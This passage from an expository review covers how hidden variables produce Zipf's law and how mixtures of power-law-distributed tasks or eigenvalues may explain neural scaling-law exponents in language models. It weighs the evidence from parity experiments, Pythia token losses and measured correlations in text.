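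### When the mixture fails

To produce Zipf's law, a hidden variable has to push most components in the same direction. Suppose every flip uses its own coin, picked at random each time, instead of one coin for all 1,000 flips. The hidden variables vary as widely as before, but each flip comes up heads half the time, independently of the others. Every record then has the same energy, 693, so Zipf's law no longer holds. More generally, with a separate hidden variable for each of n components, the variance of the energy grows only as n, while Zipf's law requires it to grow as n².

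Even a single shared variable can fail to produce Zipf's law if it changes which components are active without changing how varied the patterns are. Aitchison and colleagues' example is a ring of neurons, each with a preferred direction. As the hidden direction turns, the peak of activity moves around the ring, but its height and width stay the same. The entropy hardly changes, so the energies stay close together. If the overall firing rate varied too, Zipf's law would hold. The law also fails if the first few components fix all the others, since adding more components then adds no variety.

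Gaps in the energy distribution also cause deviations from Zipf's law. If the 1,000 flips come from one of two coins, one fair and one that lands heads a tenth of the time, nearly all records have energies near 325 or 694. Between these values the energy rises by about 370 but the logarithm of the rank by only about 255, so frequency falls with rank much faster than it would under Zipf's law. A peak causes a much smaller deviation. When Aitchison and colleagues put half the probability on one energy and spread the other half evenly, the plot showed only a small blip. Gaps matter more because the formula contains the logarithm of the probability, which changes little when the probability doubles but falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

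Finally, the system must have enough components. The derivation drops terms that become small only relative to N, so in a small system they can still bend the curve. But large systems are hard to sample. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* simulates 80 spins with a hidden field only twice as broad as the spins' resolution. Even with 100 million samples, the measured rank plot was completely flat.

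### How much is left to tune?

The mechanism needs no tuning in the sense that it works over a wide range of settings, though not all. In Schwab and colleagues' test with 100 spins, the spread of the hidden field could change a hundredfold and Zipf's law still held, whereas a magnet leaves its critical point when the temperature changes by a few degrees. The mechanism also produces an exponent of 1 without adjustment, while many other power-law mechanisms allow a range of exponents.

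The hidden variable must still vary over a range that is broad compared with the system's resolution. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement puts biological systems in a special regime. A retina that barely responded to ordinary changes in light would need an enormous number of cells to show Zipf's law, so the law is evidence that the cells are well adapted to their visual input. Defenders of a critical retina also appeal to adaptation, but they think it tunes the network to a critical point. The account leaves more unexplained for words, because so few word classes have to cover the range without gaps. Lestrade regards the exponent of 1 as an accidental result of the classes' relative sizes.

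Ngampruetikorn, Nemenman and Schwab put tuned and untuned systems on one scale in *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components*. They call criticality extrinsic if it comes from a hidden variable that fluctuates independently of the system, and intrinsic if it comes from interactions tuned to a critical point. The connection is easiest to see in the magnet where every spin interacts equally with every other. A standard mathematical identity turns it into a set of independent spins that share a fluctuating field φ, which is the same form as the hidden-variable model. Here, though, the interactions generate the field, and its variance depends on the number of spins:

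$$\text{var}(\varphi) \propto N^{-\gamma}$$

| Source of the shared field | γ | Information that half the spins carry about the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions, away from the critical temperature | 1 | stops growing with N |
| Interactions, at the critical temperature | 1/2 | grows as ¼ log₂ N bits |
| Independent hidden variable | 0 | grows as ½ log₂ N bits |

N spins are enough to estimate φ with a variance of about 1/N. If φ varies no more than that, seeing half the spins reveals little new about the rest. If it varies more, one half helps to predict the other, and the information they share grows as (1 − γ)/2 × log₂ N bits. Going from a thousand spins to a million adds about 5 bits with an independent hidden variable but only 2.5 bits at the magnet's critical temperature. Ngampruetikorn and colleagues count both as critical because the information keeps growing. Since γ can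 take values in between, there is no sharp border between the two cases, and an interacting system with γ close to 0 would look the same in data as one with a hidden variable.

On this definition, Zipf's law can be a sign of criticality without being a sign of tuning. *Probabilistic models for neural populations that naturally capture global coupling and criticality* uses a stricter definition, under which a population is critical if the spread of its energy per cell doesn't shrink to zero as the population grows. A population meets this condition if its cells share a broad hidden variable that changes the entropy of their patterns. Iron at its critical temperature doesn't meet it, because the energy per atom approaches a single value as the piece of iron gets larger. A hidden variable therefore produces the strong kind of criticality that goes with Zipf's law more easily than an ordinary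 critical point does.

Simulations support this. A slightly more general magnet, with unequal spins, didn't show Zipf's law at its critical temperature in simulations with 60 spins and 100 million samples. In the magnet with equal spins, the law appears only among the rarest patterns, and with 64 spins, observing those would take around 10^20 samples. Making the field's fluctuations larger brought the curve closer to Zipf's law. A clear Zipf's law in recordings of a few dozen neurons is therefore evidence against this simple kind of magnet, but it is compatible with an independent hidden variable or with a critical system whose fluctuations hardly shrink as it grows. Recording only some of the cells doesn't make the magnet a better explanation, since the unrecorded cells don't act as a broad hidden variable for the rest.

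The hidden variable can also arise within the system. Ngampruetikorn and colleagues simulated 60 spins whose behaviour depended on the system's average activity at the two previous time steps. The system oscillated, and the size of the oscillations depended very little on the number of spins. The system followed Zipf's law over a range of settings, without tuning or external input. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023) examines the related question of apparent criticality in neural activity.

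To help separate these causes, Schwab and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies the spread of the likely hidden variable, such as the stimulus shown to a group of neurons. If the stimulus is responsible, Zipf's law should disappear as the range of stimuli narrows. If the law persists under a constant stimulus, something else must cause it, perhaps tuned interactions or a rhythm that the neurons generate themselves.

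## How does a mixture of tasks turn into a power law in the loss?

Deriving a loss curve from Zipf's law takes a theory of learning, and Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, built one around a learner that only memorizes. Each example in his model is one item from an endless list, such as a word, with a label that never changes. The learner stores every item it meets together with its label, and it makes an error only when an item is new. If item i makes up a share p_i of the data, the chance that it is missing from the first n examples is (1 − p_i)^n. The expected error on the next example is therefore

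$$E_n = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

Each term falls exponentially with n, quickly for common items and slowly for rare ones. With ten equally common items, every further example cuts the error by 10%, so the error falls exponentially rather than as a power law. But if the frequency of the item with rank i is proportional to i^(-(1+a)), the error falls as n^(-a/(1+a)). The exponent is 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.091 for a = 0.1, and Hutter's exact curves follow these predictions after at most the first few dozen examples.

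Hutter wanted to explain exponents below one half. A model with a fixed number of parameters can't produce them once it has more data than parameters, because its error then typically falls with an exponent of 1/2 or 1, depending on the loss function. He concluded that the smaller exponents of real networks require data in which there is always something left to learn. He also called his model totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, because it never generalizes from one item to another.

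### Learning tasks in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced Hutter's items with skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. Their model assumes that a network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is needed follows a power law. In the simplest version, each example depends on a single quantum, which is the latent variable that the loss curve averages over.

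Let the frequency of task k be

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+a)}}{\zeta(1+a)}$$

where ζ(1+a) is the sum of k^(-(1+a)) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that learning a task lowers the loss on its examples from b to c. A network that has learned the first n tasks pays c on those and b on all the rest, so its average loss is

$$L_n = c + (b-c)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; c + \frac{b-c}{a\,\zeta(1+a)}\,n^{-a}$$

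The last step replaces the sum with the integral of k^(-(1+a)) from n to infinity, which is n^(-a)/a. The constant c is the irreducible loss, and the reducible loss falls as a power of the number of tasks learned.

To turn n into parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every task takes up the same number of them. Ten times the parameters then hold ten times the tasks, and the reducible loss falls as N^(-a). For data, they assume that learning a task takes a fixed number of examples, τ. A training set of D examples contains about D p_k examples of task k, so the last task learned is the one for which D p_n = τ. This gives

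$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(1+a)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L - c \propto D^{-a/(1+a)}$$

Hutter's learner is roughly the case τ = 1. The same exponent applies to training steps if the number of steps needed to learn a task is inversely proportional to its frequency.

Increasing the data lowers the loss less than increasing the parameters by the same factor, because each new task is rarer than the one before and so takes more data to learn. If a is 0.34, ten times the parameters cut the reducible loss to 46% of its previous value. Ten times the data provide enough examples for only 5.6 times as many tasks, which cuts it to 56%.

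The model therefore predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, but in Kaplan's fits it is larger. Under the model, Hoffmann's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly close to Hoffmann's fitted value of 0.28 but well below Besiroglu's 0.37.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, places both models in a family he calls Santa Fe processes. Each token consists of a fact and its value, which never changes. The value is unpredictable the first time the fact appears and fully predictable afterwards. Dębowski also proved a version for more general data, where the two exponents become upper limits on how fast the loss can fall.

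The original model treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, so the scarcer resource alone should determine the loss, whereas Hoffmann's formula adds a term for each. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) modifies the model so that parameters and data jointly determine how many skills the network learns. How much a larger network helps then depends on how much unique data there is.

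The power law changes little if the loss on an unlearned task is −log p_k instead of a constant, which makes the loss higher for rarer tasks. The reducible loss gains a factor that grows as log n, but the curve still approaches a straight line on a log-log plot. The exponent for n does change, to a + s, if learning the task of rank k reduces the loss by an amount proportional to k^(-s) each time the task comes up.

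Michaud and colleagues tested the derivation on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. Each task is to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a 100-bit string is odd or even. Extra bits indicate which task applies, and task frequency falls as a power law in rank, with an exponent of 1.4. Small networks learned most tasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

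The predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. Part of the gap arises because rare tasks took fewer steps to learn than expected. The number of steps scaled as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, and using this value in the derivation raises the prediction to 0.35. The finite number of tasks may explain part of the remaining gap. With only 500 tasks, the loss after learning n of them is proportional to n^(-0.4) − 500^(-0.4), which falls faster than n^(-0.4) from the start.

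Mathematicians have since proved that the mechanism works in a few special cases. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) lists three: associative memories, the parity problem itself, and regression on the output of a two-layer network in which each neuron acts as a task.

### Eigenvalues in place of task frequencies

Theories of linear regression have the same structure without discrete tasks. Instead, the network has to learn how its target depends on various directions in the input data. Each direction is an eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue measures how much the data vary along it. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) notes that these eigenvalues follow power laws in natural images and in the internal representations of language models.

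Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a case in which the correspondence is exact. Their linear model predicts each word from the one before it and minimizes the squared error, and its eigenvalues are the word frequencies. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, reduces the error along each eigenvector exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. If the frequency of the k-th most common word falls as k^(-(1+a)), the loss after t steps falls as t^(-a/(1+a)), as in the quantization model.

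Other work extends this in several directions:

- Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, split the error of kernel regression, which is linear regression on transformed inputs, into one part per eigenvector. An additional example reduces the error by a larger percentage where the eigenvalue is larger.
- Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a model with finite data, finite parameters and a finite list of directions. It needs a power-law spectrum to produce a power-law loss, and the power law breaks down once the training set or the model outgrows the list.
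- Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, let the model see each example only once and derived a loss of the same form as Hoffmann's, with a constant and separate power-law terms for parameters and data.
- Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, showed that the exponents for compute depend on the complexity of the target as well as on that of the data. They found four main regimes, depending on whether model capacity, noise from the optimizer or the embedding of the features matters most.

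The regression theories also describe how the error on a task keeps shrinking as examples accumulate. The quantization model leaves this out, because in it a task adds nothing further to the loss once the network has learned it. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) uses both approaches to predict how a model's loss depends on the proportions of different kinds of training text, and it adds the regression version to capture this gradual improvement. The main weakness of the regression theories is that most of them keep the features fixed, whereas language models learn their features during training. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore doubt that fixed-feature theories offer much guidance about language models.

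### When is a sum of exponentials a power law?

Hutter's learner and the regression models all average over exponential decays with different rates. Their reducible loss has the form

$$L(t) = \int_0^\infty \rho(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda$$

where t is the number of examples or steps, λ is the rate at which the network learns a given task, and ρ(λ) describes how much of the initial loss belongs to tasks with rates near λ. The quantization model replaces the exponential with a sudden drop at about t = 1/λ, which makes little difference when the rates cover a wide range. By time t, the network has mostly finished with the tasks whose rates are well above 1/t. Late in training, the shape of the curve therefore depends only on ρ near zero.

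If ρ(λ) is proportional to λ^(β−1) near zero, the integral falls as t^(-β) for large t. Conversely, by Karamata's Tauberian theorem, if L(t) falls as t^(-β) for large t, the part of the initial loss with rates below λ must be proportional to λ^β as λ approaches zero. An average of exponentials therefore becomes a power law in the long run only if its slow rates follow a power law. Task frequencies that fall as k^(-(1+a)) meet this condition with β = a/(1+a).

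Many broad distributions of rates don't meet this condition, or meet it with the wrong exponent. If task frequencies fall exponentially with rank, ρ is flat near zero and β is 1. Hutter found this 1/n curve, which is much steeper than those of real language models. Any finite list of tasks has a slowest rate, so its curve must eventually fall exponentially. Hutter tested a text of about 20,000 words, in which more than half the distinct words occurred only once. A power law fitted the error reasonably well for moderate amounts of data, but with more data the true error fell faster than the power law.

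A log-normal distribution of rates is harder to detect. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 150, and time is measured in units of one over the median rate, the slope of the loss on logarithmic axes is about 0.23 at t = 10, 0.37 at t = 1,000 and 0.52 at t = 100,000, so the curve never becomes a power law. But a straight line through the points at t = 10 and t = 1,000 is only about 8% too low in the middle, and a slightly low estimate of the irreducible loss would hide most of that error. Broad mixtures therefore produce approximate power laws over two orders of magnitude much more easily than they produce exact ones.

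### Why an exponent of exactly 1 isn't enough

The earlier argument, in which a hidden variable produces Zipf's law without tuning, can't supply the task frequencies for this derivation of the loss. It gives an exponent of exactly 1, which means a = 0, and the formula for the loss breaks down at that value. The sum of 1/k over an endless list is infinite, so the frequencies can't add up to 1 unless the list is finite.

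If task frequencies have an exponent of exactly 1 and the list stops after M tasks, the share of the reducible loss left after learning n tasks is roughly 1 − log n/log M. Every tenfold increase in n therefore removes the same amount of loss. The table compares a list of a million such tasks with an endless list whose exponent is 1.1.

| Tasks learned | Loss left, exponent 1, a million tasks | Loss left, exponent 1.1, endless list |
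|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 24% |

Between 100 and 10,000 tasks, the logarithmic curve stays within about 6% of a power law with an exponent of 0.15. Beyond that range, it drops more and more steeply on logarithmic axes and reaches zero, while the other column keeps falling by a fifth with each tenfold increase.

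Kunstner and Bach found the same behaviour in their word-prediction model. With an exponent of 1 and a vocabulary of d words, the relative loss after t steps of gradient descent is about 1 − log(2t)/log d. For a vocabulary of 32,000, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 steps and cutting it to a tenth takes about 5,700. Results on real web text with a vocabulary of this size were close to the prediction. They concluded that the usual form of neural scaling law applies only when the exponent is above 1.

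How fast the loss falls then depends on how far the task-frequency exponent is above 1. If task frequencies had the same exponent as the words in *Moby Dick*, about 1.05, the exponent for loss against data would be only 0.048. A task-frequency exponent of 1.10 would nearly double that. Hoffmann's parameter exponent would require a task-frequency exponent of 1.34. Calling all of these "roughly Zipfian" is too vague to predict how fast the loss falls.

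Dębowski used estimates of how a text's entropy grows with its length, rather than word counts. These estimates correspond to a frequency exponent of 1.25, which gives loss exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. These loss exponents are two to three times Kaplan's but closer to Hoffmann's.

The two arguments also apply to different things. The hidden-variable argument ranks the joint states of a system, such as complete firing patterns or complete records of 1,000 coin flips, but a learner doesn't need to master these one by one. In the example with a new coin for each record, the records follow Zipf's law, but a predictor only needs to estimate one number, the coin's chance of heads. After n flips of a coin, a sensible estimate of this number gives an excess loss of only about 1/(2n) per flip. This is the ordinary curve for a model with one unknown parameter, and it doesn't depend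 on the Zipfian distribution of records. Only a learner like Hutter's, which would memorize each record separately, would have a Zipfian list of tasks to learn.

*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) also makes this objection with biased coins. It argues that a power law in how surprising the data are is necessary but not sufficient. The hidden variables must also keep supplying new information that helps prediction at every scale, which a coin's bias soon stops doing. That seems right, and it means that the Zipf's law found in neurons or words can't simply be carried over to tasks. The essay also notes that an exponent of exactly 1 would make the total information infinite, so the tail has to be slightly steeper. The quantization model doesn't address why real tasks would have such a tail.

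### What is generic about the mixture?

Defenders of the mixture account call it generic because it needs no tuning, and they are right in the sense that any positive value of a gives a power law. Changing a from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the exponent of the loss, but the loss still follows a power law. How a network learns each task also hardly matters, because gradual and sudden learning lead to the same exponent.

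But because a can take any positive value, the mixture account doesn't explain why the loss has one exponent rather than another. Maloney and colleagues describe this as a lack of universality, because data with different spectra give different exponents. At critical points in physics, by contrast, systems that differ in detail often share the same exponents. If language models trained on very different text had exactly the same exponent, that would be a coincidence in the data under the mixture account.

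The form of the tail is an assumption too. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), which derives scaling laws from a list of patterns much like Michaud's, holds that the observed scaling laws require the pattern frequencies to have a power-law tail with an exponent above 1. That inference is sound within such a model, but it infers the tail from the loss curve, so the tail can't also explain why the loss follows a power law. An explanation would need evidence about the task frequencies that doesn't come from the loss curve.

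Even when the data are known to contain a power law, it may not control the loss. *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial languages generated by grammars whose rules have Zipf-distributed frequencies. When the task was to classify whole sequences, the rule frequencies determined the exponent of the learning curve. When the task was to predict the next token, as language models do, the exponent depended only on the grammar's hierarchical structure.

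## Do language and language models contain such a mixture?

If the mixture account is right, text must require very many separate skills, and the frequencies of the rare ones must follow a power law with an exponent above 1. Researchers can't observe either condition directly in text. Michaud and colleagues built both conditions into their parity problem, so it tests only whether networks behave as the theory predicts when the conditions hold.

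### An artificial mixture

The networks, which had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, learned most tasks abruptly during training while the average loss fell smoothly. The average loss also fell smoothly as the training set grew, but a network didn't learn a given task at all below a certain number of examples, and above that number the loss on the task fell close to zero. The results for network size were noisier, perhaps because the random starting weights influenced which tasks a small network learned.

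Michaud and colleagues also varied how steeply the task frequencies fell. The loss curves always looked like power laws, but their exponents differed from the predicted values. When the frequencies fell slowly, the loss fell with data considerably faster than predicted. The likely cause is the stopping rule, which ended training when the average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the rarer tasks. When they also counted tasks learned after that point, the number of learned tasks grew with the data roughly as predicted.

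These tasks are independent, but real skills may depend on one another. A network can hardly learn to debug a loop before it has learned what a loop is. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, studied this case with parity tasks arranged in trees, where the answer to one task is used to compute the next. One of their experiments showed that a network can improve at a single task in several steps. Each of 32 tasks combined a parity of its own with a parity that all of them shared. The loss on one such task first dropped to half a bit, when the network had learned the task's own parity, and stayed there until the network learned the shared one.

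Dependence also changes the order of learning. In trees with two levels, networks learned the simpler parent tasks first when child tasks appeared only 1.1 times as often as their parents. When child tasks appeared five times as often, networks learned most of them before their parents, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parent's answer. The order depends on a task's frequency divided by its difficulty, given what the network has already learned.

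This needn't destroy the power law. If the number of examples needed to learn the task of rank k grows as k^δ, the data exponent changes from a/(1+a) to a/(1+a+δ), where 1+a is the exponent of the task frequencies. With a = 0.34, a δ of 0.5 lowers the data exponent from 0.25 to 0.18. Adding δ makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because nobody has measured δ for language. Minniti and colleagues assumed δ was zero and set the frequencies themselves. Their parameter exponents were within 6% of the predictions, but their data exponents were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

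In their experiment closest to language, Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer on 300 examples to write numbers in English words. They extracted 13 candidate skills from its training history. The network learned three of them almost immediately and the rest in separate bursts, and the rarer ones tended to come later. But number names follow a short, known procedure, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested their framework on natural language or large language models.

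### What happens to single tokens?

Michaud and colleagues studied natural language using Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters excluding embeddings. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. The losses did not cluster around two values, which they would have done if every token depended on a single skill that a model either had or lacked. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, as the theory predicts. But most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

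The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but more typically a token's loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics for these patterns. They call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill, and polygenic if many skills each help a little. They concluded that, if their theory is right, most tokens are polygenic.

That condition matters because researchers can fit the theory to almost any curve by counting a steep drop as one skill and a gradual decline as many. They decide which only after seeing the curve, whereas in the parity problem the tasks are fixed before training starts. Any falling curve can also be split into small drops, so a smooth decline over seven model sizes could reflect twenty sudden improvements or none. Some of the steep drops could be noise, because each model size was trained only once. Michaud and colleagues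 said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything is learned in discrete pieces, and said it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the skills behind polygenic tokens. A network's parameters move in many directions during training. The team picked out the directions in which the loss had the highest curvature and calculated how much of each example's improvement came from movement along each one. They then grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered only the position of the digit being predicted. Splitting the loss by direction also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. The method also found groups of examples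 in English text that shared an interpretable skill.

This is better evidence for separate skills than the raw curves, since the method used no information about carrying, but it's weaker evidence that networks learn those skills suddenly. The method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changes most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The results also depend on the choice of directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that their method works with any choice, and another could divide the same smooth loss differently.

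Gradual learning leads to the same exponent, however, so the mixture account doesn't depend on sudden learning. It does need task frequencies to follow a power law, and none of these experiments measured that in natural text.

### Counting skills with gradients

Michaud and colleagues made a first attempt at such a measurement. A token's gradient lists how the loss on that token would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. Two tokens that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so grouping tokens by gradient might sort them by skill. The size of each group would show how often the skill is needed.

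The calculation takes a lot of computing power, so the team used only the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens. They chose tokens that the model predicted with a probability of at least 90%, and left out those it could have copied from a repeated phrase earlier in the text. Many of the groups made sense. In most, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for the same reason, but one group consisted of different numbers that each continued a numbered sequence.

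Excluding the largest model, which didn't fit the trend, the average loss of the Pythia models fell as a power law in parameter count, with an exponent of 0.083. The theory then requires group sizes to fall as a power law in rank, with an exponent of 1.083. Since nobody knows the right number of groups, the team repeated the clustering with many numbers and measured the slope of the envelope, the line that encloses all the resulting curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the exponent was about 1.24. The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and described the result as very roughly compatible with the theory.

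The measurement is too imprecise to test the theory well, because its interval of 1.04 to 1.44 also includes the 1.34 implied by Hoffmann's parameter exponent. The target is also doubtful, because the exponent of 0.083 seems to describe the total loss, while the theory is about the reducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that allowing for an irreducible loss nearly doubled the exponent for Pythia models. A similar increase here would move the target to about 1.15.

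Michaud and colleagues tested the method on the parity problem, where they had set the exponent to 1.4, and it returned about 1.1. That error of 0.3 is almost twice the gap between the measured and expected values for language. In a separate simulation, noisy gradients with many dimensions produced curves with irregularities like those in the language data. The team described the method as neither very principled nor scalable, and called its assumption that each token depends on one skill "likely unrealistic".

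The choice of tokens is also a problem. The loss exponent depends on the rare skills that a network has yet to learn, but the sample consists of tokens that a very small model already predicts confidently. Even a perfect clustering would have described only the common skills, and a power law among those needn't extend to the rare ones.

### Predicting the exponent from text

In the strongest recent test of a data-based explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues measured two properties of text, rather than trying to count skills, and used them to predict how fast the loss falls as the training data grow.

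One is how much context helps. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token when the previous n tokens are known, meaning the loss of an ideal predictor that sees only those n tokens. More context can't make an ideal prediction worse, so H_n falls towards a limit, H_∞, as n grows. The other property is how strongly tokens at a distance n are correlated. For every pair of vocabulary items, the team compared how often the two occur n tokens apart with how often they would do so by chance. They collected the differences in a large matrix and took its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it. They assumed that both quantities follow power laws:

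$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{correlation at distance } n \propto n^{-\beta}$$

The derivation starts from the fact that a learner can't use a correlation it can't detect. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A real correlation at distance n stands out only if n^(-β) is larger than that, which sets a horizon n* beyond which context is useless to the learner:

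$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the network makes good use of everything within the horizon, its loss is close to the entropy at that distance, and so

$$L - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The team tested this on TinyStories, which contains simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, ten times the data should extend the horizon 3.7-fold and cut the reducible loss by 35%. To check the predictions, the team trained transformers from scratch on portions of each data set and made sure that larger models wouldn't have done better.

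| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlation) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all training sets | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, especially for a formula with no adjustable constants. On TinyStories, however, the measured exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger training sets, and with all twelve sizes its range barely reaches the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length, which may explain the drift.

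They also tested the theory by plotting the loss against the amount of data separately for each number of context tokens, n. These curves differ widely, but the theory implies that they should coincide if the data axis is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They did for most of the models. The exception was a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama and trained on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7. A β of 0.65 would predict a data exponent of 0.25, but the model's loss was compatible with 0.185. The team did not explain this discrepancy.

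The prediction is only partly independent of the loss curve. The team never fitted the curve of loss against data, but they derived γ from the losses of trained networks. They couldn't calculate H_n by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so they used the losses of the models trained on the most data, which lie slightly above the true entropy. This is acceptable because very different predictors gave consistent results, including one that only looks up matching passages in the training text. For WikiText, the estimate of γ rests on only three points. The correlations in WikiText also decay in two stages, and the team used the stage up to a distance of 32 tokens.

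Both γ and the measured data exponents appear to come from straight-line fits to the total loss, without subtracting the irreducible loss. This matters less than usual here, because it affects the prediction and the measurement in the same way. But it makes 0.185 and 0.141 comparable with Kaplan's 0.095, which is also for the total loss, and not with Hoffmann's 0.28. It also makes the difference between the two data sets harder to interpret. A data-based theory predicts that different texts have different exponents, but Liu and Gore, who think the data hardly affect the exponent, could reply that two texts with different irreducible losses would show different slopes even if their underlying exponents were the same.

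This account differs from the mixtures discussed so far because the loss doesn't average over hidden tasks, some common and some rare. Longer context can help with any prediction, and distant tokens take more data to exploit because their correlations are weak, not because a skill is seldom needed. The arithmetic is similar, though, if we treat using the nth token of context as a task of rank n. That task lowers the loss by an amount proportional to n^(-(1+γ)) and takes about n^(2β) tokens of data to learn. In the quantization model, a task's frequency determines both how much it lowers the loss and how much data it takes to learn, so a γ of 0.325 would give a data exponent of 0.325/1.325, or about 0.25. In TinyStories, the data needed grows faster with n than the quantization model implies, which lowers the exponent to 0.185.

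Correlations in iron at its critical temperature also fall as a power of distance. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the correlations in language may come from its hidden hierarchical structure. Their derivation works for any positive β, so it doesn't require a special setting like iron's critical temperature.

Their theory does depend on the network, because it assumes fast learning within the horizon. The team checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at those lengths approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell. They expect shallow networks to learn too slowly to meet this condition and to have smaller exponents. They tested horizons of only a few tens of tokens, or about a few sentences, whereas the largest models read contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

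### Blending different kinds of text

A theory based on skills should also predict what happens when the mix of training data changes. Dai and Zheng applied the quantization model to training sets that blend several domains, such as code, books and Wikipedia. They assumed that all domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each has its own power-law tail of specialized ones. A network has to divide its limited capacity among these tails. Adding more code to the blend makes rare coding skills more valuable, so the network learns more of them and fewer of the rare skills needed for books. The loss on books therefore depends on the amount of code, even if the amount of book text stays the same.

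They compared this model with published results for 64 language models of a billion parameters each, trained on different blends of 17 domains. They fitted three constants per domain, 51 in total, to some of the blends and predicted the losses for the others with an average error of 2.06%. The best earlier formula had 595 constants and an error of 2.21%, while a simpler earlier one had 34 constants and an error of 2.96%.

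But the pure quantization model makes the clearly wrong prediction that no training blend can do better than one that matches the target data. Suppose the goal is a low loss on equal parts of code and Wikipedia. In the model, a network trained on equal parts already divides its capacity in the way that minimizes this loss. In practice, the best training blend often differs considerably from the target.

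Dai and Zheng fixed this with the regression version of the theory. It adds an error term for each domain that shrinks as the network sees more examples from that domain, even for skills the network has already begun to learn. The best blend then gives extra weight to the domains that are harder to learn. With five constants per domain, the average error fell to 1.53%.

This version also worked on larger models. The team fitted it to models with 200 million parameters, calculated the best blend of four domains for 700 million parameters, and trained a model on that blend. The model had a lower loss than one trained on the best blend for 200 million parameters. In a second test, with seven domains, the team fitted it to models with 122 million parameters and calculated a blend for a billion. This blend did as well as one from an earlier formula whose constants came from much larger models,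 including some of the target size.

This is useful evidence that different kinds of text compete for a network's capacity, but weaker evidence that task frequencies follow a power law. The skills within each labeled domain are still hypothetical, and Dai and Zheng obtained each domain's exponent by fitting losses instead of measuring how often anything occurs. In the version that predicts best, networks keep improving gradually at each skill, so its success doesn't support the idea that they learn skills in discrete pieces.

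## Why do capability curves follow power laws when single problems do not?

A benchmark is easier to study than text because it is a fixed list of problems. Researchers can let a model attempt each problem many times and count the successes, which directly measures the mixture of success rates across problems.

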